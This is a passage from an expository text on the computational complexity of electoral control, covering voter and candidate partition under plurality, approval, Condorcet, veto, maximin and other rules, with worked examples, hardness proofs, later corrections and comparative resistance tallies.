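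Under Condorcet voting, one voter can tip several contests at once, and another can tip the same contests in a different pattern, so their effects partly cancel and partly reinforce each other. Bartholdi and colleagues give this as the reason why Condorcet voting resists control through the voters. Votes interact in the same way under approval voting. Under both rules, finding a split that elects a chosen candidate is NP-complete. Blocking a candidate is much easier, because the chair needs only one rival in each group to stop that candidate.

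### The puzzle behind the proofs

The hardness proofs for both rules use Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a standard NP-complete problem. Given 3k items and n sets of three items each, the problem is to decide whether some of the sets together contain every item exactly once. Such a selection is called an exact cover, and it always has k sets.

For example, take six items and the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,5}, {2,5,6} and {3,4,6}. The first two sets form the only exact cover, because every other pair shares an item.

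### Electing a candidate under Condorcet voting

Bartholdi and his co-authors turn such a puzzle into an election with one candidate for each item and three more, c, x and y. The chair wants c to win. For the six-item puzzle, the election has 13 voters:

| Voters in general | In the example | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | c first, no preference among the rest |
| n + 1 − k | 5 | x first, y second, no preference among the rest |
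| One for each set | 6 | The set's three items first, x last, no preference among the rest |

Voters with no preference between two candidates do not count in that contest. In the full election, c loses to y by five votes to two and to each item by three to two, and c beats only x, by eight to five. The chair therefore needs c to win one group and x to win the other.

The chair uses the exact cover to split the voters, putting c's two supporters in the first group with the voters for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. In that group, each item has one vote to c's two, and c also beats x and y. The second group contains x's five supporters and the other four set voters, so x beats everyone there by five to four. Candidate c then wins the final.

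No other kind of split works. The chair can safely put c's supporters in the first group and x's in the second, as under plurality. All six set voters rank x last, so x can win the second group only if at most four of them are in it, and at least two must therefore join c's group. If two of the set voters in c's group share an item, that item ties c at two votes each, which is enough to stop c from being the Condorcet winner. The sets in c's group must therefore not overlap, and two non-overlapping sets contain all six items. In general, at least k set voters must join c's group, and k non-overlapping sets contain all 3k items.

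*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) identifies and repairs a flaw in this proof. The 1992 model requires every voter to rank all the candidates without ties, but the voters in the construction are indifferent between many of them. Filling in the missing preferences arbitrarily would change the pairwise totals.

The 2008 paper also notes that Bartholdi and his co-authors assumed, without saying so, that every group elects a winner, and that their construction depends on this. In the 13-voter election, suppose the chair puts only one set voter with c's two supporters. In the other group, x ties with every other candidate at five votes each, so there is no Condorcet winner. If that group could send nobody to the final, c would win unopposed, and the chair would not need an exact cover.

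The repaired proof uses strict rankings. Its candidates are the items, c, and two others, r and s:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k + 1 | s > r > all items > c |
| n − 1 | all items > c > r > s |
| n − k + 2 | c > r > all items > s |
| One for each set | r > the other items > c > the set's items > s |
| One for each set | r > the set's items > c > the other items > s |

Here c can beat only s in a final, so s must win the other group. Everyone except the k + 1 supporters of s ranks s last, so at most k other voters can be in that group with them.

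Removing those k voters must also let c win the first group. Without the supporters of s, r leads c by k − 1 votes and each item leads c by k − 3. (If k is less than 3, the puzzle is small enough to solve directly.) To overturn r's lead, the chair must move k voters who prefer r to c. If these come from the fourth row of the table, an item's lead over c falls by one for each moved voter whose set does not contain it and rises by one for each whose set does. As a result, c beats an item by one vote if exactly one of the k sets contains it, but loses to it by one vote if two of them do. The chair therefore needs k sets that do not overlap, which is an exact cover. Moving voters from the last row does not help, because each of them prefers c to too many items.

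The paper uses a variant with one fewer supporter of s for a related voting rule. This variant also works when a group without a Condorcet winner sends nobody forward, so Condorcet voting is resistant to constructive control in both models.

### Electing a candidate under approval voting

Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the same puzzle for approval voting. Under ties-promote (TP), the six-item puzzle becomes an election with 19 voters, and the chair again wants c to win:

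| Voters | Yes votes |
|---|---|
| 6, one for each set | y and the set's three items |
| 3 | c and all six items |
| 3 | c only |
| 3 | x only |
| 4 | Everyone except x |

Every candidate has ten Yes votes except x, who has three. Yes votes do not change when other candidates drop out, so c would tie with anyone but x in a final. The chair therefore needs c to be the only winner in one group and x to be the only winner in the other.

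Candidate x can win a group only if y has at most two Yes votes there, so that group can contain at most two set voters. In the other group, c must beat every item. Since c and each item are tied overall, x's group must include, for each item, at least one voter who approves the item but not c. Only set voters do this, so the set voters in x's group must together cover all six items, and two sets can do this only if they form an exact cover. With {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, x wins one group with three Yes votes to y's two, and c wins the other with ten Yes votes to each item's nine.

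This construction does not work under ties-eliminate (TE), because c could also win if the candidates in the other group tied. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors therefore build an election in which the chair needs a tie. For the same puzzle, this election has 26 voters. x has eight Yes votes, y has twelve, and every other candidate, including c, has six. c therefore cannot beat anyone in the final and must be unopposed there to win.

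The new election has six additional candidates, each tied with c overall. For each of them, one voter approves only that candidate and y. The chair must keep these six voters out of c's group, or c would not finish ahead of the additional candidates. In the other group, y gets six Yes votes from them and one from each set voter needed to cover the items. With two set voters, y has eight votes and can tie with x, so TE eliminates both. With three, y has nine and wins the group, since nobody else has more than eight in the whole election, and then beats c in the final by twelve to six. The chair therefore again needs a cover of only two sets.

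As with plurality under TP, these proofs need many candidates. With only three, a computer can check every distinct split.

### Blocking a candidate

Now suppose the chair wants to stop c, who would be the sole winner of a single election. Under both rules, c would also win any final, because removing other candidates changes neither pairwise results nor Yes votes. The chair must therefore prevent c from winning either group, but it doesn't matter who wins instead.

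In each group, some rival must at least tie with c, and as under plurality, the two rivals must be different. The algorithm by Hemaspaandra and her co-authors tests each pair of rivals, a and b, to see whether a can stop c in the first group while b stops c in the second.

For each pair, the algorithm needs only four counts:

| Count | Condorcet: order of a, b and c | Approval: Yes votes among a, b and c |
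|---|---|---|
| W_c | c first | c only |
| L_c | c last | a and b only |
| S_a | a > c > b | a only |
| S_b | b > c > a | b only |

The lead of a over c in the first group and the lead of b over c in the second must both be at least zero. A voter in W_c lowers the lead by one in whichever group the chair chooses, and a voter in L_c raises it by one. The S_a voters are most useful in the first group and the S_b voters in the second, where each adds one to the lead. Under approval voting, the chair can put voters who approve a and c in the first group and those who approve b and c in the second, where they change neither lead. Voters who approve all three or none do not matter.

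The two leads can therefore add up to at most L_c + S_a + S_b − W_c. This total must not be negative, which gives the test

W_c − L_c ≤ S_a + S_b.

If a pair passes, the chair puts the S_a voters in the first group with an equal number of W_c voters, or all of the W_c voters if there are fewer. Everyone else, except the voters who approve a and c, goes in the second group. Candidate a then at least ties with c in the first group, and the inequality ensures that b at least ties with c in the second.

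Hemaspaandra and her co-authors give a Condorcet example with seven voters. Two rank the candidates c > a > b, and the other five each have a different one of the remaining rankings. Candidate c beats both rivals by four votes to three. W_c is 3, L_c is 2, and S_a and S_b are both 1, so the test holds, with 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The chair puts one voter with a > c > b and one with c > a > b in the first group, where a and c tie and nobody wins. The other five voters form the second group, where b beats both a and c by three to two. Candidate b is alone in the final and wins, although c would have beaten b there.

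### Ten approval voters

In the approval example, four voters approve only c, three approve only a, and three approve only b. W_c is 4, L_c is 0, and S_a and S_b are both 3, so the test compares 4 with 6.

| Round | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single election | 3 | 3 | 4 | c wins |
| Group 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | a goes forward |
| Group 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | b goes forward |
| Final | 3 | 3 | – | a and b tie |

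The first round has no ties, so this split works under both tie rules. Unlike in a plurality final, c's four supporters do not move to another candidate, because they approve neither a nor b.

TP makes blocking somewhat harder, because a tie would send c to the final. Each rival must therefore lead c by at least one vote, which changes the test to

W_c − L_c ≤ S_a + S_b − 2.

The ten-voter election just meets this limit. If c had five or six supporters, the chair could stop c from winning under TE but not under TP. With seven, the chair could not stop c under either.

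### A correction in 2026

Under TP, passing this test is not enough, because candidate a also needs at least one vote to take the lead in the first group, and b needs one in the second. The original algorithm rejected a pair unless at least one voter approved a alone and at least one approved b alone. It did not account for voters who approve both a and b but not c, who can provide the missing vote in either group.

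In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and her co-authors published a correction with a seven-voter example. Two voters approve a and c, three approve b and c, one approves only a, and one approves a and b. Candidate c wins the single election with five Yes votes to four each for a and b. Nobody approves b alone, so the old algorithm would have reported that control was impossible. But the chair can group the two voters who approve a and c with the one who approves only a, and a wins that group three to two. In the other group, b beats c four to three.

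The corrected algorithm rejects a pair for this reason only if L_c is zero and at least one of S_a and S_b is also zero. (The correction's second example, with eight voters, mistakenly counts the last two voters under S_b; they must approve both a and b.) The original algorithm could miss a successful split, but every split it produced worked. Approval voting remains certifiably vulnerable to destructive control under TP. The correction credits Kerstin Neu with finding an example on which the original algorithm failed.

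As with plurality, the chair can plan for a safer margin. If a and b must each lead c by at least t votes, 2t replaces 2 in the test, and S_a + L_c and S_b + L_c must both be at least t.

### When blocking is easier

The results for voter partition under the three rules are:

| Voting rule | Constructive control | Destructive control |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, TE | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Plurality, TP | Resistant | Resistant |
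| Approval, TE | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Approval, TP | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Condorcet | Resistant | Vulnerable |

To elect c under approval or Condorcet voting, the chair must put c ahead of every rival in a group at the same time. Blocking c is easier because the chair can choose one rival for each group and ignore how the others do.

Hemaspaandra and her co-authors also give a more general reason why blocking should not be the harder task. If c is not the sole winner, then somebody else wins or ties for first, or nobody wins. In an election that always has a winner, a chair could therefore decide whether c can be blocked by checking whether each rival can at least tie for first. A fast method for that check would also be a fast method for blocking. The argument compares blocking with a constructive goal that allows ties, not with making someone the sole winner.

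Blocking is not always easy. Plurality under TP resists both kinds of control. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* shows that Copeland voting, which gives candidates a point for each pairwise win and a fixed share of a point for each tie, also resists both under either tie rule. A rival's Copeland score depends on contests with all the other candidates, so the chair cannot tell whether a will stop c by looking only at how voters rank a, b and c.

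*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* proves that no voting rule makes a constructive control problem identical to a destructive one, even when the two have the same label. For partitions, an election with one candidate and one voter shows this. Every split leads to the same result, so only a constructive chair succeeds if the candidate wins, and only a destructive chair succeeds otherwise.

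## Splitting the candidates instead of the voters

A committee chair can split the candidates by dividing rival proposals into two groups for preliminary votes. Everyone still votes in every round. Researchers call this a "run-off partition" if both groups go through a subelection, and usually just "partition of candidates" if one group goes straight to the final.

### Unseating a plurality winner

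Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a plurality election with seven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | c > a > b > d |
| 2 | a > d > b > c |
| 2 | b > d > a > c |

Candidate c wins the single election. A chair who wants to stop c can put a and c in one group and b and d in the other:

| Round | a | b | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single election | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | c wins |
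| Subelection, a and c | 4 | – | 3 | – | a goes forward |
| Subelection, b and d | – | 5 | – | 2 | b goes forward |
| Final | 5 | 2 | – | – | a wins |

The split also works if only a and c hold a subelection. Candidate a wins it and then wins the final with five votes, against two for b and none for d. The split fails if only b and d hold a subelection, because b wins it and joins a and c in the final, where c gets three votes and a and b get two each.

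Candidate c beats any two or three rivals at once, because the four voters who don't support c split their votes among them, but loses to each rival alone by four votes to three. If both groups in a run-off partition have at least one member, the final has two candidates, so c loses. The chair can also choose which rival wins. For example, if d is alone in one group, c wins the other and then loses the final to d, who is nobody's first choice.

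### Why plurality and Condorcet voting change places

The two forms of candidate partition have the same classifications:

| Voting rule | Constructive control | Destructive control |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, TE or TP | Resistant | Resistant |
| Condorcet | Vulnerable | Immune |
| Approval, TE | Vulnerable | Immune |
| Approval, TP | Immune | Immune |

Bartholdi and colleagues noticed that plurality, with ties excluded, is vulnerable to constructive control when the chair splits the voters but resistant when the chair splits the candidates. The reverse is true of Condorcet voting.

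Their explanation is again whether the chair's choices interact. The choices interact under plurality, where the effect of moving one candidate depends on who else is in the round. Under Condorcet voting, the ballots determine the result of every pairwise contest in advance. These results form a graph, with a point for each candidate and an arrow from the winner of each contest to the loser. Splitting the candidates determines which points appear in a round but doesn't change the direction of any arrow.

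The proof that plurality is resistant to constructive control uses an election in which the chair's candidate c can beat only one opponent, f, in the final, so f must win the second group. That group must also contain a strong candidate x, who would beat c in the first group. The chair can move c's other rivals to the second group too, but each of them takes votes from f, and if too many move, x wins there. The chair therefore needs a small set of rivals whose removal makes c the plurality winner. Bartholdi and his co-authors had already proved that finding such a set is NP-complete.

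For destructive control, Hemaspaandra and her co-authors reuse the election they built from Hitting Set, in which c loses only if the field contains w and a solution to the puzzle. This time the puzzle needs no restriction, because c's supporters all vote in every round and the chair cannot divide them. Candidate c never ties for first place in a subelection, so the result holds under both tie rules.

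As with voter partition, the problem is easy to solve when there are few candidates. Even twenty candidates allow only 524,288 run-off partitions, and a computer can try them all.

### Finding the split under Condorcet voting

Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives an election with three voters, who rank the candidates b > d > c > a, c > a > b > d and a > d > b > c. Every pairwise contest ends two votes to one:

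| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b and d |
| b | c and d |
| c | a |
| d | c |

Suppose no candidate beats every other, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the chair wants to elect c by a run-off partition. For each candidate y whom c beats, the algorithm of Bartholdi and his co-authors tries to make y the winner of the other group. It puts each remaining candidate who loses to c in c's group, and each of the others who loses to y in y's group. If some candidate loses to neither, the algorithm tries a different y. If every y fails, control is impossible. Once the pairwise results are known, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of candidates.

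In Yang's election, c beats only a, but a beats both b and d. The chair puts c in one group and the other three candidates in another. Candidate a wins the second group and then loses the final to c. The same method can elect a or b, but not d, because d beats only c, and b loses to neither c nor d.

A successful split also works in the other form of candidate partition if c's group goes straight to the final, since c beats everyone else in that group and also beats y.

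The algorithm is for elections in which each group must elect a winner. If a group without a Condorcet winner sends nobody forward, a simpler method is to put c alone in one group and everyone else in the other. If nobody wins the other group, c is unopposed. Otherwise, c only has to beat that group's winner. In Yang's election, even d can win if placed alone, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so their group has no winner. The method fails only if some rival beats all the other rivals and c does not beat that rival, in which case no other split would work either.

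### Why some winners are safe

The chair could change the result of Yang's election only because nobody wins it without a split. A Condorcet winner would win under any partition of the candidates. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors derive this from a version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires a sole winner to remain the sole winner in every smaller field that includes them.

Condorcet and approval voting satisfy the axiom, since removing candidates changes neither pairwise results nor Yes votes. Plurality violates it. In the seven-voter election, c wins when all three rivals run but loses to each one alone.

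Suppose that c is the sole winner of the single election under a rule that satisfies the axiom. If c's group holds a subelection, c is also the sole winner there, because the subelection is a smaller field containing c, and so c advances to the final under either tie rule. If the group holds no subelection, c goes straight to the final. The final is also a field drawn from the original candidates, so c wins it alone. The chair therefore cannot block c in either form.

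The axiom applies to smaller sets of candidates but not to smaller groups of voters, so it does not prevent a chair from blocking a Condorcet or approval winner by splitting the voters.

A rule can be vulnerable to constructive control and immune to destructive control, even though electing one candidate means blocking the others. Under such a rule, a constructive chair can change the result only if the single election has no sole winner. This can happen under Condorcet voting, where there may be no winner at all, and under approval voting, where several candidates may tie.

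Hemaspaandra and her co-authors illustrate the approval case with two voters. One approves a, b and c, and the other approves only a and b, so a and b tie with two Yes votes each and c has one. The chair puts a and b in one group and c in the other. Under TE, a and b eliminate each other, and c wins in either form of candidate partition.

More generally, if c is not already the sole winner, the chair counts how many other candidates have the highest total. If there are at least two, the chair puts everyone except c in one group, where the leaders tie and nobody advances. If there is only one, control is impossible, because c can at best tie with that candidate. The number of Yes votes for c makes no difference, so this method could elect a candidate nobody approves of.

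Under TP, every candidate with the highest total wins or ties for first in their group, so all of them reach the final. They tie again there, or win outright if there is only one, so the final has the same winners as the single election and no candidate partition can change the result.

These results assume that voters keep the same Yes marks throughout. In practice, a voter who approves neither finalist might want to mark the better one Yes. *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2008) studies a variant that combines approvals with rankings and adjusts such ballots. The variant resists constructive control, including control by candidate partition.

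### Path independence

Under TP, approval voting has a property that Plott (1973) studied under the name "path independence": the result does not depend on how the options are divided along the way. If f(S) is the set of winners from a field S, the condition is

f(A ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ f(B))

for all fields A and B. The right-hand side describes a run-off partition in which all tied winners go forward. Bartholdi and his co-authors point out that a chair who splits the candidates is looking for an election that violates path independence.

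*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) says that the economist Kenneth Arrow thought a society's choices should be path independent, and it describes a sufficient condition found by Plott. Choosing the options that no other option is better than is path independent if, whenever a is better than b and b is better than c, a is better than c. Comparing candidates by their Yes totals meets this condition, but comparing them by majority vote does not, because majorities can form cycles.

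The condition is stricter for rules that always choose exactly one winner. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* states that such a rule is path independent only if it always picks the highest remaining option in one fixed ranking. When majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. So if a rule always elects one candidate and follows the majority whenever there are only two, the chair can change the winner of some elections by splitting the candidates.

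### Choosing the order of pairwise votes

Legislatures often decide by a series of votes, each between two options. The first two options compete, the winner faces the third, and so on to the end of the list. Yang calls this the amendment procedure and names the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland among the countries where it is common. Bartholdi and his co-authors treat it as a special case of candidate partition.

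In Yang's three-voter election, the order of the votes can make any of the four candidates win:

| Order | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, c, b, a | d beats c | b beats d | a beats b | a |
| a, c, d, b | c beats a | d beats c | b beats d | b |
| b, a, d, c | a beats b | a beats d | c beats a | c |
| b, a, c, d | a beats b | c beats a | d beats c | d |

Bartholdi and his co-authors find a favourable order by searching the graph of pairwise wins. The search first finds everyone the chosen candidate beats, then everyone those candidates beat, and so on. If it reaches all the candidates, the chair lists them from the farthest to the nearest, with the chosen candidate last. Each survivor can then lose to a later candidate one step nearer, until the last one loses to the chosen candidate.

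For d, the search reaches c in one step, a in two and b in three, which gives the order in the table's last row. A run-off partition could not elect d when each group had to have a winner, because it allows only one intermediate opponent, while a series of votes allows a chain of any length.

If the search misses some candidates and there are no pairwise ties, each candidate it missed beats every candidate it reached, so one of the missed candidates will win whatever the order.

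A favourable order is easy to find when one exists, but one seldom does. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, tested 135 real sets of rankings with an odd number of voters. In the 108 sets with three or four options, changing the order never changed the winner under the amendment procedure. In the 27 with more options, an average of 3.5% of the losing options could win under some other order.

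Many other European parliaments use the successive procedure, which considers one option at a time and adopts the first that a majority prefers to all the options still to come. Even a Condorcet winner can lose under this procedure. If three voters rank the options a > b > c > d, d > a > b > c and b > c > a > d, then a beats every other option in a pairwise contest. But if a comes first on the agenda, it fails, because only one voter ranks it above all the others. If b comes next, it wins, because two voters prefer it to both c and d.

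To make an option win under this procedure, the chair can build the agenda backwards. The chair puts the chosen option last, then keeps adding to the front any option that a majority does not prefer to everything behind it. In tests by Bredereck and colleagues, the chair could make an average of 15.7% of the losing options win when there were three or four options, and 8.1% when there were more.

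Researchers outside computer science have also studied agenda control. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to keep. It concluded that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, but left open how widely this holds.

Voters may limit this control by voting strategically. In Yang's election, the order b, a, c, d gives the voter who ranks the candidates c > a > b > d their last choice, d. If this voter supports b instead of a in the first vote and everyone otherwise votes sincerely, b survives and then beats both c and d. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) describes earlier research as finding that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. But that research considered only amendment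 agendas, and Congress often uses other kinds. When Ordeshook and Schwartz included all the agendas that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda had more influence on the outcome, even with strategic voters.

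## Results for other voting rules and what the tallies mean

After plurality, approval and Condorcet voting, researchers went on to classify most of the other well-known voting rules:

- **Bucklin voting** starts by counting first choices, then adds second choices, then third choices, until some candidate appears on more than half the ballots. Whoever appears on the most ballots at that point wins.
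- **Fallback voting** works in the same way, but voters rank only the candidates they approve of. If nobody reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins.
- **Sincere-strategy preference-based approval voting** (SP-AV) is the variant of approval voting mentioned earlier, which adjusts ballots that no longer distinguish between the remaining candidates.
- **Normalised range voting** has voters score every candidate, then stretches each ballot to the full scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 5, 1.25 and 0.
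- **Veto** counts only last places, and the candidate with the fewest wins.
- **Maximin** scores candidates by how many voters prefer them to their toughest opponent, and the highest score wins.
- **Copeland voting** counts pairwise wins, usually with half a point for each tie. **Llull voting** gives a full point for a tie.
- **Schulze voting** compares candidates through chains of pairwise wins, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A candidate wins if no rival has a stronger chain to them than they have to that rival.
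- **Ranked pairs** accepts pairwise results from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The winner is the candidate whom nobody beats in the accepted results.

In the table, R means resistant and V means vulnerable. The entries for candidates cover both forms of candidate partition and both tie rules, because the results are the same for all of them under these voting rules.

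| Voting rule | Candidates, constructive | Candidates, destructive | Voters, TE, constructive | Voters, TE, destructive | Voters, TP, constructive | Voters, TP, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| Normalised range | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| Bucklin | R | R | R | R | R | Open in 2012 |
| SP-AV | R | R | R | V | R | R |
| Veto | R | R | V | V | R | R |
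| Maximin | R | V | R | R | R | R |
| Copeland, Llull | R | V | R | R | R | R |

*Control in Computational Social Choice* leaves partition out of its overview, so these results come from separate papers. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues, 2012) classifies the first and third rules in the table. It shows that control sometimes works for Bucklin's last entry, but leaves open how hard it is to find.

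Menton and Singh published results on partition under Schulze voting in 2013. Ranked pairs has had less attention. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) lists ranked pairs as resistant to adding and deleting both candidates and voters, but gives no results for partition.

A small election from Erdélyi and his co-authors' paper shows how candidate partition can change a Bucklin result:

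| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a > c > b > d |
| 2 | b > d > c > a |
| 1 | d > a > c > b |

A majority is four votes, and no candidate has four first choices. With second choices added, a has four votes, c and d have three each and b has two, so a wins. Suppose the chair puts b alone in one group. Among the other three candidates, the two voters who ranked b first now have d first and c second. With second choices added, a still has four votes but c has five, so c advances and beats b four to two. Removing a candidate moves every lower-ranked candidate up a place, so the chair's choices interact, as they do under plurality.

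### Veto: a tie among everyone who is not last

Voter partition under veto is extremely easy when ties eliminate, as Maushagen and Rothe (2016), in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*, showed. Suppose eleven voters choose among a, b and c. Eight rank c last, two rank b last and one ranks a last. The chair wants c to win, and puts the eight voters who veto c in a group of their own:

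| Round | Vetoes for a | Vetoes for b | Vetoes for c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single election | 1 | 2 | 8 | a wins |
| Group 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | a and b tie, and nobody goes forward |
| Group 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | c goes forward |
| Final | – | – | – | c wins unopposed |

This works because a veto ballot counts against only the voter's last choice and treats the other candidates equally. If all the voters in a group have the same last choice, all the other candidates tie, and TE eliminates them.

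With three or more candidates, the same split works unless some rival has no vetoes. That rival would have none in either group, so c could not be the sole winner of either group. With only two candidates, veto is majority voting, and c must already be the sole winner.

With three or more candidates, a chair can always keep c from winning, however people vote. The chair picks any rival d and puts all the voters who veto d in one group, where c ties with every candidate except d. Nobody in the other group vetoes d, so c can at best tie there. In the eleven-voter election, a chair who wants to stop a can group the two voters who veto b. Candidates a and c tie in that group and are eliminated, while b wins the other group with no vetoes and is unopposed in the final.

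Under TP, the split that elected c would send all three candidates to the final, and a would win as before. Maushagen and Rothe proved in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* that voter partition under veto is NP-complete with TP. When a candidate misses the final, each ballot that vetoed that candidate instead vetoes its lowest-ranked finalist, so the chair's choice of finalists determines which of them receive those vetoes.

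The proof starts from a puzzle with n sets of three items each. The task is to choose items so that every set contains exactly one chosen item. The election has a candidate for each item, the chair's candidate c, and a rival w. No voter ranks w last, so w always reaches the final. To send c and the chosen items there too, the chair forms a small group with one voter for each unchosen item, who vetoes that item. The other candidates get no vetoes in that group, so they tie and go forward, and w wins the other group.

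The items have so many vetoes that only c or w can win the final. Their vetoes come from three kinds of voters:

- n − 1 voters always veto c.
- For each set, three voters each rank a different pair of its items last, with w just above. If one of the set's items is in the final, one of these voters vetoes w. If two or three are, none does. If none is, all three do.
- For each set, another 2n voters rank its items last, with c just above. They veto c only if none of the items is in the final.

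Suppose at least one item reaches the final, s sets have no item there, and t sets have more than one. Counting a lead as having fewer vetoes,

c's lead over w = 1 − t − 2(n − 1)s.

With two or more sets, c wins only if s and t are both zero, which means the chair has solved the puzzle. If no item reaches the final, c loses heavily. Adding a voter who always vetoes c turns the one-vote win into a tie, so we can use the same puzzle to show that blocking w is also hard.

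Veto therefore has the same partition results as plurality. Both are scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. In their 2016 paper, Maushagen and Rothe called a complete classification of control under scoring rules a challenging open problem.

### Maximin: why blocking is harder than under Condorcet voting

Under Condorcet voting, a chair can stop a candidate from winning a group by using one rival who at least ties with that candidate. Under maximin, the rival also needs a good enough score against every other candidate. Maushagen and Rothe used this in *The Last Voting Rule Is Home* to prove that maximin resists every kind of voter partition.

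Their TP proof uses the same exact cover problem as the one for Condorcet voting, with 3k items. The chair can stop a Condorcet winner w only if two rivals, p and d, each win a group. In the group that p has to win, w scores 2k − 1, and p has 2k − 1 votes against each item. The chair can add k voters, each of whom represents a set and prefers p to its three items. To beat w, p must reach 2k, which takes one more vote against every item, so the k sets must cover all 3k items with no overlap.

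### Counting resistances

As the results accumulated, researchers began to compare rules by how many types of control they resist. The usual list has 22 types. Twelve are partitions: two forms of candidate partition and one of voter partition, each with two tie rules and two aims. The other ten involve adding or deleting candidates or voters. Most of these totals come from Erdélyi and colleagues:

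| Voting rule | Resistant | Immune | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Normalised range | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Bucklin (one type open) | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| SP-AV | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Plurality | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Copeland | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| Llull | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| Approval | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Fallback and normalised range voting are vulnerable only to destructive control by adding or deleting voters. Under normalised range voting, for example, the chair can take each rival in turn and add the ballots that most favour that rival over the target. Erdélyi and his co-authors considered destructive control less important than constructive control, and so called the search for a natural, broadly resistant rule "essentially completed".

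Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe had already designed an unnatural rule with a perfect score. Their hybrid elections combine several voting rules and use numbers as the candidates' names. With three rules, the election uses the first if every candidate's number is divisible by three, the second if every number leaves a remainder of one when divided by three, and the third otherwise.

A hybrid resists every type of control that any of its components resists, as long as the components ignore the candidates' names. If control is hard under the second rule, a reduction can number the candidates so that every number has a remainder of one. The hybrid then behaves like the second rule, even after the chair splits the candidates, because the candidates in any smaller field still have that remainder. A fast way to control the hybrid would therefore also control the second rule.

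Erdélyi and colleagues call this system artificial and say that nobody should use it and that it was never meant to be used. It also shows a weakness in the tally, which gives the hybrid a full score for hard cases that hardly ever arise. If candidates receive their numbers at random, most elections with more than a few candidates will have mixed remainders and use the third rule, and a chair may find those elections easy to control.

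Fallback voting also benefits from this effect, but to a lesser degree. A Bucklin election is a fallback election in which every voter approves of every candidate, so each hardness proof for Bucklin carries over to fallback. These proofs remain valid even if real fallback voters approve of only two or three candidates.

Counting resistances also leaves out immunity, the stronger protection. Approval voting comes last with four resistances, but it is immune to nine other types of control, meaning a chair can never succeed with them. Counting both, approval has 13 protections and Llull has 14, and all of Llull's depend on computational difficulty.

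The tallies also depend on which types of control are counted. More than half of the 22 types involve partitions, which are irrelevant to an organisation that always votes in a single round. Plurality gets eight of its 16 resistances from candidate partition, but it is vulnerable to control by adding or deleting voters, and Copeland voting resists both.

The labels also depend on intricate proofs, some of which have turned out to be wrong. In 2013, Menton and Singh published a proof that Schulze voting resists constructive control by deleting candidates. In 2024, Maushagen and colleagues found a counterexample, a small logical puzzle that has a solution but that the proof converts into an election the chair cannot control. They repaired the proof by changing how many voters have each ranking, so Schulze voting is still classified as resistant to this type of control.

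### When two types of control are the same problem

A tally can also count the same problem twice. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton found that some types of control "collapse", meaning that they succeed in exactly the same elections under every voting rule. They considered 44 types, because each of the 22 has one version that counts a shared victory as a win and one that does not.

One collapse concerns destructive control by candidate partition under TE, where it makes no difference whether both groups hold a subelection or only one does. In either form, the chair can stop c exactly when there is a set of candidates D, including c, in which c would not be the sole winner if everybody voted.

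If such a set D exists, the chair makes it one group and has it hold a subelection. Since c is not the sole winner there, TE keeps c out of the final. This works whether the remaining candidates hold their own subelection or go straight to the final.

Suppose the chair has stopped c by some partition. If c missed the final, c was not the sole winner of its group, and D is that group. If c reached the final, c was not the sole winner there, and D is the set of finalists. Success in both forms therefore depends on whether some set D of candidates contains c but does not have c as its sole winner.

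The proof holds for any voting rule. It also shows that a chair who can stop c from winning alone can keep c out of the final, and so can prevent a shared victory too. Four of the 44 types are therefore a single problem, which accounts for six collapsing pairs. A seventh pair comes from TP, when the chair must prevent even a shared victory. The same argument works there if D is a set in which c does not win at all.

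This condition also explains why destructive candidate partition is easy under maximin. If c is a Condorcet winner, c wins alone in every set. Otherwise, some rival beats or ties c in a pairwise contest, and D can consist of c and that rival. So the chair only has to check whether c is a Condorcet winner. Under TE, the same test works for Copeland, Llull and Schulze voting, and for ranked pairs if no pairwise contest is tied. Maushagen and Rothe showed that the test also works for maximin under TP.

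Carleton and colleagues point out that classifying both types in a collapsing pair separately is unnecessary work. Maushagen and Rothe avoided this for veto by proving that one form of destructive candidate partition is hard under TE and citing the collapse for the other.

Removing the duplicate also changes the rankings. Plurality resists both forms of destructive candidate partition under TE, and Copeland voting resists neither. If the two forms count as one type, plurality drops from 16 resistances to 15 and ties with Copeland.

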